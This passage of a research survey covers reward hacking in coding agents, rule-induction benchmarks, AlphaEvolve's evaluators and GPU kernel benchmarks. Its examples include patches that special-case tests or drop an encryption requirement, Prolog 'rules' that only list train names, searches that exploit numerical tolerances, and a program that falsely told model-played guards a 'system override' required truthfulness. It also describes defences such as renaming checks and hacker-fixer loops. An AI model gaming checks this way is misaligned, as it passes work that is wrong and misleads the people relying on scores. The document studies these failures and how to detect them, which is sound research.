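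Some of the wrong fixes resembled GenProg's output. One patch to a login service removed the requirement for an encrypted connection. Another loaded only 400 of the 589 language modules it should have. Other patches special-cased the tests, including one that checked for the random numbers used in them and returned stored answers.

Rajan's method found lower rates of wrong fixes in two other training sets, 5.4% in data from R2E-Gym and 2.3% in a sample of NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces. The check on the NVIDIA sample was lighter and probably missed some. Two of the nine wrong fixes found there passed because the developers had bundled unrelated work into the same change and the tests covered only that work, so a patch could ignore the issue completely and still earn full reward.

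The reference fix is an imperfect standard, since in 15 of the harmless SWE-smith cases the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did. Rajan did not test whether the wrong fixes harmed the models trained on them. Zhang's experiment on short exercises found little harm from weak tests, but nobody has shown that this holds for whole repositories.

### Hackable tasks and leaderboard scores

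If weak tests inflate benchmark scores, models should pass hackable tasks more often than others, and at first sight they do. Across 134 public submissions to SWE-bench, the pass rate was 28.6 percentage points higher on the 28 tasks that Sonnet 5.5 could hack than on other tasks that people rated equally difficult.

Most of this gap arises because some tasks are easier to pass than others, whether or not the patch is correct. An attacker can hack a task only by writing a patch that runs and passes the tests, so hackable tasks tend to be the easier ones to pass. Sonnet 5.5 passed 32 of the 49 tasks, correctly or not, and those 32 show nearly the same gap, 27.1 points. When Rajan drew random sets of equally passable tasks, 9% of the sets had a gap at least as large as that of the hackable tasks. Combining three runs of the attacker gave a clearer result, with only 1.4% of random sets matching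 the gap. Weak tests therefore probably raise scores, but only modestly.

Rajan also examined patches that five leading models had submitted to DeepSWE, a newer benchmark of feature requests. An attacker could hack 9 of its 112 tasks, but Rajan confirmed only 12 of the models' 1,344 passing patches as wrong, or 0.9%. A separate audit called TestJack, which Rajan cites, rejected 43.5% of passing DeepSWE runs. The two audits covered different models and runs, but much of the gap may come from what each counted as wrong. In Rajan's data, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) differed from the reference on a stated requirement. Two models then screened these differences, and a stricter review cut the number to 12. Rajan presents 0.9% as a lower bound, and the true rate could be well above it.

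### New tests that reject the reference fix

The obvious defence is to add a test for each hack, and language models can write tests easily. In Rajan's first attempt, a model wrote tests meant to block the known hacks on 11 tasks. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result when run on the reference fix, 65 (61.9%) failed, so adding them would have made the grader reject the project's own solution. The tests failed because of ordinary mistakes, such as expecting a function to decode HTML characters when its job is to encode them, or setting up an example with a programming error.

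A model judging the tests overestimated how many hackable tasks they had repaired. It reported 7 of 8, but when Rajan ran the tests on both the reference fix and the hacks, only 1 of the 7 repairs was confirmed. The first version of the paper had relied on the model's judgment and reported 9 of 11 tasks repaired.

Rajan's later method accepts a test only if the reference fix passes it and the wrong patch fails it. This worked much better, producing a valid test for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes Rajan had by then found in the SWE-smith data. Each test blocks one known patch but may leave other hacks open, and it could also reject a correct solution that differs from the reference. More tests can shrink the specification gap, but they still check only a sample of behaviour, whereas a proved specification covers every input.

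### Repeated attack and repair

Since one repair often leaves another weakness, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) automate the cycle of finding and fixing weaknesses in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, using three language-model agents. A hacker tries to pass a task's verifier without doing the task. If it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier to block that hack. A solver then attempts the task honestly, and the change stays only if the solver can still pass. The cycle repeats until the hacker fails several times in a row or the budget runs out.

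They applied it to benchmarks in which agents work at the command line. Before any repair, leading models could hack 323 of 1,968 such tasks (16%) without seeing the verifier's code. On 77 tasks from one of these benchmarks, Terminal-Bench, the loop reduced the success rate of Gemini 3.1 Pro's attacks from 39% to 17%, even though the hacker and fixer ran on a weaker model, Gemini 3 Flash. On KernelBench, where models write fast routines for graphics processors, the rate fell from 76% to zero. KernelBench's tasks share one verifier, so a repair found on one task protects all the others, while Terminal-Bench's tasks have less in common.

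*Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) combines the loop with isolation. Some attacks tamper with the grader instead of doing the task, so the system copies only the expected output files into a separate environment and grades them there. Every repaired grader must also accept a stored set of honest solutions. The results below are for attacks by Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

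| State of the verifier | Attack success | Attack success when the attacker can read the verifier | Honest solve rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 69.9% | 99.3% | 93.1% |
| Separate environment only | 30.1% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| After the loop | 12.1% | 63.1% | 91.2% |

Isolation alone more than halved the success of ordinary attacks, but it barely helped against attackers who could read the verifier, because they could write outputs that satisfied its exact checks without touching the grader. The loop addresses those checks directly, but 63.1% of attacks with access to the verifier still succeeded after it. Designers therefore still depend heavily on keeping the verifier secret.

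The 12.1% is an average over single attempts, but a search makes many attempts. Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 three attempts per task, and at least one succeeded on 17.6% of tasks. If every task had been equally weak, three attempts would have succeeded on about 32% of them. The remaining weaknesses are therefore concentrated in a minority of tasks, where a longer search would probably find them repeatedly.

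Removing the loop's steps that protect honest solutions cut attack success further, to 7.5%, but it also lowered the honest solve rate to 71.2%. Much of the apparent security therefore came from rejecting honest solutions. Gains against ordinary attacks also slowed quickly, with attack success at 18.3% after two rounds, 13.1% after five and 12.1% after fifteen. On SETA, a set of automatically generated tasks, Opus 5 still succeeded in 35.1% of attacks after hardening. Each repair starts from a hack found by the loop's own hacker, so a stronger model may find others.

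Designers can also build these defences in from the start. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark in which agents extend the same program over 5 to 15 steps. After each step, a separate environment rebuilds the program from source and runs it under an account that cannot read the expected outputs. For tasks that reward speed, the grader creates new inputs at grading time. During development, one test submission appeared to make an encryption routine 194 times faster by storing results and reusing them when an input repeated. Changing the inputs on every timed run removed the advantage. Where the official tests are public, the grader often adds altered versions whose answers an agent cannot have memorized.

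### Where attacks mostly fail

Rajan ran similar attacks on four benchmarks released in 2026. Sonnet 5.5 attacked each task both with the tests visible and with them hidden. A passing submission counted as a hack only if it then failed a new check that the reference solution passed.

| Benchmark | Tasks attacked | Tasks hacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-bench Pro V2 | 100 | 23 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 112 | 9 |
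| Terminal-Bench 4.1 | 62 | 2 |
| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | 67 | 1 |

SWE-bench Pro V2 did worst, even though its maintainers had spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. One hack replaced a program for rewriting database queries with a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another added a security option that blocked only the two arguments used in the tests.

Tasks in Terminal-Bench-Science require scientific results, such as fitted parameters or reconstructed maps. Rajan tested this benchmark harder, giving an agent up to an hour per task and telling it to work out how the grader behaved and try at least three kinds of attack. The agent was not allowed to read the tests or tamper with the grading. It passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. This is probably partly because many of the graders compare the result with a value the agent cannot see, so a shortcut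 passes only if its result is close to that value.

Zero successes in 61 single attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 5%. The attempts also could not reveal errors that nobody thought to try. To look for those, Rajan damaged correct outputs from 40 tasks in known ways and ran the real graders on 780 damaged versions. Five of the 40 graders accepted an output that was clearly wrong. One passed a map whose values were all 34% too high. Another checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks when the locations that the task asked for were missing. The attacks had found none of these five weaknesses.

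### From SWE-bench Verified to FrontierCode

SWE-bench Verified is no longer the standard test of coding ability, partly because of the opposite error, rejecting correct patches. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it after auditing 138 problems that its o3 model could not solve consistently. At least 59.4% of these problems had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. Most of the faulty tests were too narrow, requiring details of the original fix that a correct solution need not share. One imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working patch failed unless it happened to use that name.

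Some of the answers had also appeared in the models' training data. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the reference fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Given a short hint, GPT-5.2 wrote out the reference fix for one of the Django tasks in Rajan's sample. Memorizing the original fix helps a model pass narrow tests, because the fix contains the arbitrary names that those tests require. A higher score may therefore reflect exposure to the benchmark more than skill. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

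OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but according to Rajan, it estimated in July that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. Rajan attacked a version released after the later repairs.

Even accurate tests would leave out much of what a project wants from a patch. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, found that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The patches came from agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, which, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback. This rejection rate is far higher than Rajan's rates of wrong fixes, but the two are compatible because maintainers can reject a patch that works.

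Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, built the FrontierCode benchmark around that broader goal. It grades patches on correctness, the quality of their own tests, style, and whether they keep to the task (*Introducing FrontierCode*). The project's maintainers write the criteria, and the grading combines unit tests with written rubrics. *FrontierCode 2.0*, released in October 2026, adds larger tasks and puts more weight on thoroughness. A patch that fails any blocking criterion scores zero. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% on version 2.0, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and Grok 4.7 fell from 47.6% to 28.6%.

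These criteria are closer than a test suite to what maintainers want, but a fixed program cannot check all of them. When a language model has to decide whether a patch is thorough or well designed, the benchmark again relies on a learned judge.

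## Rule induction graded only on its labels

Gaps in a software project's tests are to be expected because its requirements are hard to write down in full. Logic puzzles allow a much more exact checker, but some language models still pass such a checker without doing the task.

The puzzles come from SLR-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *SLR* (Helff, Omar et al., 2025). It tests inductive reasoning, which means inferring a general rule from examples. Each task gives facts about the cars in a set of trains, such as their colour, length and type of wall, and labels each train eastbound or westbound. The model must write a rule in Prolog, a logic-programming language, that picks out the eastbound trains. The 20 difficulty levels range from 2 trains and a one-condition rule to 32 trains and a five-condition rule.

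The checker adds the model's output to the facts about the trains and runs the result as a program. It accepts the output if the program derives "eastbound" for every eastbound train and for no westbound one. It doesn't compare the output with the hidden rule that produced the labels, because several rules can fit the same trains and the designers wanted to accept all of them.

### A rule, a list and a disguised list

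Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, illustrate the weakness with two trains. Train0 has a red car and goes east, while train1 has a blue car and goes west. The checker would accept any of these outputs:

- `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).` This is a real rule: a train is eastbound if it carries a red car.
- `eastbound(train0).` This only lists the eastbound train by name.
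- `eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,car0).` This looks like a rule, but it means that a train is eastbound if it has the particular car called car0. Only train0 does, so it is the same list in disguise.

With the plain list, the program derives that train0 is eastbound because the list contains that statement. It can't derive the same for train1, and Prolog treats whatever it can't derive as false, so both labels are correct. But either list would label any new train westbound, whatever its cars were like.

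GPT-5-mini answered one task with a plain list of train names. On another, GPT-5 disguised its list by joining the names of individual cars with "or". Special-cased software patches exploit the same kind of gap.

### Harder tasks and longer reasoning

Helff and colleagues gave each model one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 50 from each level. They counted an accepted answer as a shortcut if it worked only because of the names of particular trains or cars. Eight models they classed as trained without RLVR, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and the Ministral 3 family, produced no shortcuts.

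Among the other models, shortcuts were far more common on harder tasks. Helff and colleagues counted 40 in the ten easier levels and 458 in the ten harder ones. GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the GPT-5 family, produced about three-quarters of the total, but excluding it still leaves 4 in the easier levels and 128 in the harder ones.

A label-only check can make such a model look much better than it is. On the hardest quarter of the tasks, GPT-5-nano found a real rule 3% of the time and submitted a list 74% of the time. It would therefore score 77% on a label-only check, compared with 50% for the full-size GPT-5, which almost never used lists. By contrast, more capable models generally cheated more in *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gave models coding tasks that they could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time on one set. The patterns may differ because any model can write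 a list of names, whereas gaming a large program's tests takes skill.

Users can set how much GPT-5-mini reasons before answering. On the same tasks, it produced 0 shortcuts at low effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high (the high-effort counts by difficulty add up to 83), so differences in task difficulty can't explain the rise. Helff and colleagues also found more shortcuts among answers with longer reasoning, but that is weaker evidence because hard tasks tend to draw longer reasoning.

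Their online *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* also has results by effort for other models. The last column below is the share of accepted answers that were shortcuts.

| Model | Effort | Tasks solved with a real rule | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Shortcuts among accepted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | Low | 54.8% | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | Medium | 67.8% | 32 | 5% |
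| GPT-5-mini | High | 79.5% | 83 | 9% |
| GPT-5-nano | Low | 37.8% | 70 | 16% |
| GPT-5-nano | Medium | 47.0% | 368 | 44% |
| GPT-5-nano | High | 51.0% | 325 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Low | 44.2% | 4 | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | Medium | 55.0% | 57 | 9% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | High | 67.5% | 11 | 2% |

GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS 120B take the most shortcuts at medium effort. Longer reasoning may give a model time to run out of plausible rules and fall back on a list, but also time to find a rule that works. GPT-OSS 120B fits this explanation, since its accuracy rose sharply between medium and high effort as its shortcuts fell. GPT-5-nano's smaller drop in shortcuts may be due more to malformed answers, because the share of its outputs with valid syntax fell from 99% to 85%.

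Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, found a weak form of the same trend in eight other settings. In one, a sales agent could reach its quota only by logging invalid sales. All six models they compared exploited the tasks more often at high reasoning effort than at low, but the error bars overlapped for three. For every model, more reasoning reduced exploitation in at least one setting. The two Claude models had their highest exploitation rates, or tied for them, with no reasoning. More reasoning therefore often brings more shortcuts, but neither set of results supports a general rule.

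### Whether the training causes it

Helff and colleagues describe the shortcuts as specific to models trained with RLVR, but two open models trained this way, OLMo-3 7B and 32B, produced none. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had longer RLVR training, produced 13 shortcuts. The researchers also had to presume which of OpenAI's models were trained with RLVR.

The leaderboard includes several models newer than the GPT-5 models, which date from August 2025. GPT-5.4 Mini, Gemini 3 Flash, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2.5 all produced no shortcuts. Short reasoning doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.4 Mini, which generated more text over the 1,000 tasks than GPT-5-mini did at high effort. Most of the newer entries are small or mid-sized, so they are limited evidence about current flagship models.

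OpenAI's models, including the open-weight GPT-OSS family, account for 1,111 of the leaderboard's 1,143 shortcuts. The 35 entries from other developers, many of them reasoning models, produced 32 shortcuts in 35,000 answers. RLVR alone is evidently not enough to produce shortcuts at a noticeable rate. A more likely cause is something in how OpenAI trained these models, perhaps tasks that rewarded listing the examples, but OpenAI has not published the details of that training.

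Helff and colleagues provide better evidence that training against a weak checker can teach a model the shortcut. They trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B-Think-DPO on SLR-Bench for about 500 steps each, varying only the checker that supplied the reward. One copy trained against the label-only checker, and the other against a stricter one that rejects answers tied to particular names. Throughout both runs, they scored the answers with both checkers.

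In the run with the weak checker, the label-only score and the stricter score rose together until about step 250. After that, the label-only score kept rising while the stricter score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the other run, the gap stayed near zero. The comparison is clean, but it involved one run per checker and a single 7-billion-parameter model.

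Zhang's models, by contrast, did not exploit short unit tests more as training went on, even over 800 steps. This is likely because their bugs were each specific to one exercise, whereas a list of names passes every SLR-Bench task.

Training comparisons in other settings also suggest that reinforcement learning contributes to exploitation. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four open-weight models with their versions from before reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. In every pair, the later version exploited tasks more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was much larger in coding settings than elsewhere.

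### Checking by renaming

The stricter checker relies on the fact that a general rule should not depend on what anyone calls the trains. It tests a single answer twice:

1. Run the model's output on the original task and check the labels.
2. Give every train and car a new name, so that train0 becomes t1 and car0 becomes c1, for example. Change the names everywhere in the facts and labels, but leave properties such as "red" and "short" alone.
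3. Run the same output, unchanged, on the renamed task.
4. If the output passes on the original and fails on the renamed task, count it as a shortcut.

In the two-train example, t1 still has a red car and goes east, so the red-car rule works as before. The plain list fails because it contains a statement about train0, which no longer exists, and the disguised list fails because it depends on car0, which no train now has. A simpler check that the output has the form of a rule would catch only the plain list.

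Renaming also doesn't reject good answers. If a rule mentions only properties, each step Prolog takes in applying it to the original trains has an exact counterpart for the renamed ones, so the labels must be the same. The new names have to be fresh, because a list of names could still fit by luck if the check only shuffled the old ones. The method needs only the model's final answer, so it works on closed models.

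#### What renaming misses

An answer can memorize the examples without using any names. Suppose every train has two cars, and each car has one of five colours, one of two lengths and one of two wall types, as in the easiest SLR-Bench tasks. That makes 20 kinds of car and 400 kinds of train. If the true rule is "carries a red car", 144 of the 400 are eastbound.

Suppose a task shows three different eastbound trains and three westbound ones, and the model writes a rule that describes each eastbound train in full. It might write that a train is eastbound if its first car is red, short and fully walled and its second car is blue, long and railed, or if its first car is green, and so on through all three trains.

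| Output | Labels right on the six trains | Labels right after renaming | Kinds of eastbound train it recognizes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Carries a red car" | Yes | Yes | 144 of 144 |
| List of train names | Yes | No | None, if the trains have new names |
| Full description of each eastbound train | Yes | Yes | 3 of 144 |

The descriptions remain valid under any renaming but generalize almost as badly as the list, so training against the stricter checker could still reward memorization. The near-zero gap in the controlled run doesn't rule this out, because both checkers would accept such an answer. In an earlier error analysis of SLR-Bench, Helff, Omar and colleagues found that a fifth of all outputs were rules with eight or more conditions, and that 14% of those passed. Some of them may have been such descriptions.

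One way to catch them is to test the rule on new trains, which the benchmark's generator can produce and label with the hidden rule. But this would also reject some reasonable answers. In the two-train example, "has no blue car" fits the evidence as well as "carries a red car", and a model cannot determine which one the generator used.

Another option is to penalize length. The red-car rule needs one condition about a car's properties, while the three full descriptions need 18. Researchers in inductive logic programming, the field behind these tasks, had long known about answers that just store every positive example. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2022) uses a standard remedy. It prefers the rule with the smallest total when the rule's length is added to the length of the data encoded using that rule. The SLR-Bench prompt asks for the shortest correct rule, but the checker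 doesn't measure length.

Gupta and Joshi classify renaming as a task-specific defence, and these additions are task-specific too. Each blocks one way of getting a false positive, which a designer has to anticipate.

### Whether a list is a wrong answer

One could object that the models did what the checker required, since it tests whether an output gives every train the right label, and a list does that. The checker is sound and complete for its specification, so the list falls in the specification gap rather than exploiting a bug. The checker's test is also the classical definition of success in inductive logic programming, and Helff, Omar and colleagues call their judge "perfect". On this view, the designers are at fault because they asked only for labels.

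The reply is that the models' prompt asked for more than labels. It called for a Prolog rule of the form `eastbound(Train) :- Body` that was as short as possible and determined a train's direction from its composition. A plain list does not have that form, so it breaks the instructions as written. The disguised list is harder to fault, because it has the right form and uses only the permitted vocabulary. The case against it rests on the request for a short rule and the evident purpose of the task.

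The objection is right that the checker needs repair. As long as it accepts lists, training against it will reward them whatever the prompt asks for. But a list still isn't a good answer to the prompt, because it doesn't help anyone classify a new train.

Helff and colleagues go further and suggest that the disguised lists reflect pressure to conceal the exploit. The evidence doesn't establish this, because a model trying to satisfy both the required form and the checker could write the same lists without trying to conceal anything, and the researchers had no access to GPT-5's reasoning. Confusion alone doesn't fully explain the lists either, since a list passes only if it includes every eastbound train and no westbound ones.

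## Evolutionary search against numerical scoring programs

The SLR-Bench checker accepts or rejects an answer, but many problems in mathematics and engineering need a score instead, such as how tightly shapes pack or how fast a program runs. A search against a score has no natural stopping point because it always favors a better score, and exploiting a small error in the scoring program can raise the score more than any real improvement.

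### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, a system from Google DeepMind, runs this kind of search. The user supplies a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores each candidate. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects some of the higher-scoring programs found so far.
2. A language model modifies them to produce new programs.
3. The evaluator runs and scores the new programs.
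4. The best of them join the pool from which the next round starts.

AlphaEvolve cannot edit the evaluator, so any exploit has to come from the candidates themselves.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. Most of the problems were to find an object, such as a function or a set of points, that makes some quantity as large or small as possible. The researchers usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for such objects, rather than programs that write one down directly. Each program ran for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and received the score of the best object it found. A program from a single language model call could therefore try millions of objects, which also gave the search many chances to hit an error in the evaluator.

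According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known result for 23 of the 67 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other eight.

### Loopholes in the evaluators

Georgiev and colleagues also describe a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the setup instead of solving the problem. It appeared on the first problem they tried, which was to determine how large the smallest overlap can be between a function of a given total size and copies of itself shifted by between 0 and 1. The score depended on integrals, which the evaluator could only approximate. AlphaEvolve could propose any function, and it always settled on a highly irregular one that made the approximation fail and scored impossibly high. The researchers would now allow only step functions, which are constant on each of a fixed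 set of intervals, so a program can compute their integrals without approximating their shape.

Another problem is to find the fewest triangles a network can have when a given share of its possible links are present. Mathematicians already knew the answer, a curve of minimum triangle density against link density. AlphaEvolve had to rediscover it by proposing 100 networks, each giving one point on the plot. The evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better. But the true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two points can pass below it. AlphaEvolve spaced its points so that the lines cut off as much of the bulges as possible, and it scored better than the proved optimum.

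The fix used a proven limit on the curve's slope. As link density rises, the minimum triangle density never falls and never rises more than three times as fast. Each point therefore limits how high the curve can be everywhere else. The new evaluator measured the area under all these limits combined, which can't be smaller than the true area. With this score, AlphaEvolve converged on the correct curve.

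Tao's blog post of 5 November 2025 describes an exploit of a numerical tolerance. Paul Erdős asked whether every convex polygon has a corner with no four other corners at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve searched for a counterexample using an evaluator that accepted distances as equal if they agreed to high precision. It quickly put many corners in almost the same place, so that their distances agreed within the tolerance. The evaluator the researchers published divides the error by the square of the shortest side, so crowding the corners together makes the score worse. With that change, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every corner had three others at equal distance, but none in which every corner had four.

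On other problems, the researchers describe precautions that close similar loopholes.

| Problem | What a careless evaluator could miss | Precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arranging cylinders so that every pair touches | Nearly parallel cylinders exploit rounding errors | Require all contacts to lie inside a fixed cube |
| Placing points on as many lines as possible | A point lies very close to a line but not on it | Allow only whole-number points and lines with rational slopes and intercepts |
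| Moving the largest possible sofa around a corner | The sofa cuts through a wall between two checked positions | Count only the parts that provably stay inside the corridor throughout |

These precautions can exclude valid solutions or underestimate them. Some arrangements of points and lines require coordinates that aren't whole numbers, so the search can never find them. For a three-dimensional version of the sofa problem, the strict evaluator established a volume of at least 1.81, while the researchers' best estimate for the same sofa was 1.84. The lower figure still exceeds their estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier design.

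In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) report a cruder exploit from Google DeepMind's tests of the system. Some programs returned an unexpected type of data, and the evaluator gave them high scores. The researchers built an interface that lets users try out an evaluator before a long run, with an AI agent that scans the setup for known loopholes. In their study, 11 mathematicians used it for more than 2,300 experiments.

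In a side experiment by Georgiev and colleagues, the evaluator used cheap language models to play the guards in a logic puzzle. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but the strategy averaged $83 because the models mishandled its complicated questions. Later programs reached the full $110 by falsely telling the guards that a system override required them to tell the truth. The scoring rule was a fixed program, but it depended on learned models that the search could manipulate.

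### A function that dips between the test points

A small example shows how checking only some points lets a search beat the true optimum. Suppose the task is to find a function f(x) = x² + bx + c that is never negative between 0 and 1 and has the smallest possible average there. The average is 1/3 + b/2 + c, while f(1/2) = 1/4 + b/2 + c. Therefore

average = f(1/2) + 1/12.

A valid function has f(1/2) ≥ 0, so its average is at least 1/12, or about 0.0833. The function (x − 1/2)² achieves this.

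An evaluator might compute the average correctly but check for negative values only at the ten points 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95. It would then accept f(x) = (x − 0.45)(x − 0.55), which is zero at two of those points and positive at the other eight. The function is negative between 0.45 and 0.55, reaching −0.0025 at the midpoint. Its average is 0.0808, 3% better than the best valid function's.

With 100 evenly spaced test points, the possible gain shrinks to 0.000025, but new records in this field can improve on old ones by less than that. On one of the 67 problems, AlphaEvolve lowered the best known bound by 0.000003, from 0.380927 to 0.380924.

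If the search can use other kinds of function, it can improve its score without limit. The wave f(x) = 1 − A cos²(10πx) equals 1 at all ten test points for any A, but its average is 1 − A/2, so increasing A always improves the score. With A = 100 the average is −49, although no valid function can have a negative average. Testing at 100 points would catch this wave but miss one that oscillates ten times as fast.

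### Exact arithmetic, intervals and strict scores

Computers usually store numbers in floating point, which rounds them to a limited number of digits. Exact arithmetic, such as with fractions, removes the rounding errors. It doesn't reveal the dip below zero, because the values at the ten test points really are zero or positive. The evaluator also needs a way to check the points in between. For this family of functions, the lowest value is c − b²/4, at x = −b/2. Here that gives −0.0025, so an exact check rejects the function.

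Interval arithmetic works for many functions that have no such formula. It calculates with ranges instead of single numbers, so it covers every point in an interval at once. The invalid function is x² − x + 0.2475. When x is between 0.45 and 0.55, x² is between 0.2025 and 0.3025, and −x is between −0.55 and −0.45. The function must therefore lie between −0.1 and 0.1. Because this range includes negative numbers, the evaluator cannot confirm that the function is valid and rejects it.

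The method also rejects the true optimum, x² − x + 0.25, because the function's calculated range extends down to −0.0975. The method is therefore sound but not complete. Finer intervals narrow the range. With 1,000 intervals, the evaluator accepts the optimum raised by 0.002, which has an average of 0.0853. The search then produces a function that is certainly valid but scores slightly worse.

A third approach keeps the ten test points but adds a penalty for how far the function could drop between them. Between 0 and 1, the slope of x² − x + 0.2475 is never steeper than 1, and no point is more than 0.05 from a test point, so the function can't fall more than 0.05 below the tested values. Raising it by 0.05 therefore makes it certainly valid, and the evaluator can score the raised function by adding 0.05 to the average. With this scoring, no candidate can beat 1/12. For the wave, the slope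 reaches 10πA, so the penalty is about 1.57A, three times what the wave gains, and increasing A makes the score worse. The repair to the triangle problem used a slope limit in a similar way.

Tolerances can also be safe when a theorem supports them. In one of the 67 problems, the goal is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one without overlapping. AlphaEvolve raised the best known number in 11 dimensions from 592 to 593. Its floating-point solutions could contain tiny overlaps, but a mathematical argument showed that an exact arrangement must exist if the total overlap was small enough, on the order of 10⁻²⁰.

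Strict checks are usually slower, which matters when a search makes millions of them. On another problem, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast floating-point evaluator, which they call "leaky", and a slower one that used fractions. A search can use a leaky evaluator for guidance if a strict one then decides which results to report, but it may still waste much of its effort on exploits that the strict one will reject.

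### Kakeya sets and the step to all primes

Some problems can be scored without rounding or gaps between test points. One is the finite-field version of the Kakeya problem, which concerns sets that contain a complete line in every direction. Coordinates in this version are whole numbers that wrap around at a prime p, like the hours on a clock, so three-dimensional space has only p³ points and a finite number of directions. For any one prime, a program can check every direction and count the points in the set exactly.

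The researchers wanted a small Kakeya set for infinitely many primes, so they had AlphaEvolve write a general recipe and scored it on many large ones. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it found a recipe in three dimensions that uses

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. With p = 5, for example, the set has 53 of the 125 points. This slightly improved on the best result known.

The evaluator can test only finitely many primes, so it can't establish that the recipe works for all of them. The researchers therefore gave the recipe to Deep Think, a Google reasoning system, which derived the formula for the sets' sizes and a proof. They checked the formula against the actual sizes for several primes, and AlphaProof, another Google system, put the proof into a form that a proof checker could verify. AlphaEvolve also found improvements in four and five dimensions, but the researchers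 had to check those proofs by hand. The four-dimensional proof was too difficult for AlphaProof.

A tiling puzzle from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad shows why success on the tested cases isn't enough. The researchers asked AlphaEvolve for a method that worked on grids of every size, but they scored each method only on grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36 by 36. AlphaEvolve found methods that were optimal for those grids but unreliable for other sizes.

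The other problem is to find how few different sums and products a set of N numbers can have when arithmetic wraps around at a prime. The best known construction gives roughly N^(3/2). For primes near a billion, AlphaEvolve found sets that did slightly better. The researchers concluded that the improvement came from the sets' small size and would become negligible as N grew. The scores were correct for the sets tested but did not show the improvement for large N that the researchers were looking for.

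### Speed scores for graphics-processor code

Engineers also use evolutionary search to speed up kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors. The evaluator has to check that each routine's output is correct and measure its running time. In February 2025, the company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which it said could produce routines 10 to 100 times faster than those in PyTorch. An outside user who examined some of the routines found that the system had exploited the evaluation, according to the newsletter Import AI (2025).

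Sakana AI soon issued a correction, quoted in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), acknowledging that the system had found a flaw in how the evaluation code handled memory. In a number of cases, the flaw let routines avoid the correctness check. Without that check, a routine that does almost no work scores best. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes one such memory error, in which a routine that does nothing can pass because the evaluator reads memory that still holds an earlier correct output.

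Better correctness checks still leave room for special-casing. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on KernelBench's 250 tasks. One task is to replace every negative number in the input with zero. The standard tests contain no negative numbers, so GPT-5.5 wrote a routine that recognized the size of the test input and returned it unchanged. The routine passed with a reported 374-fold speedup. The researchers added tests that multiplied the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and multiplying by −1 exposed most of the shortcuts.

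They also changed the comparison by turning on a PyTorch setting for faster matrix multiplication, which the original benchmark left off. With this change and the new tests, GPT-5.5's average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its routines were slower than PyTorch's on average. Most of this fall came from the fairer comparison, which alone affected 21.2% of the tasks, while the new tests alone affected 11.6%. The models could still produce real gains. In a lower-precision format where PyTorch already uses the fast hardware by default, GPT-5.5's routines were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch's on the middle level of difficulty.

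Each model had five attempts per task and received no feedback, so these results involve little search. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) covers agents that worked on their routines, and its checks rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5%, as exploits. The most common exploit, in 6.4% of submissions, was to calculate with fewer digits than the task required and convert the result back, which kept the error within the evaluator's tolerance. Another 3.3% replaced the timing functions.

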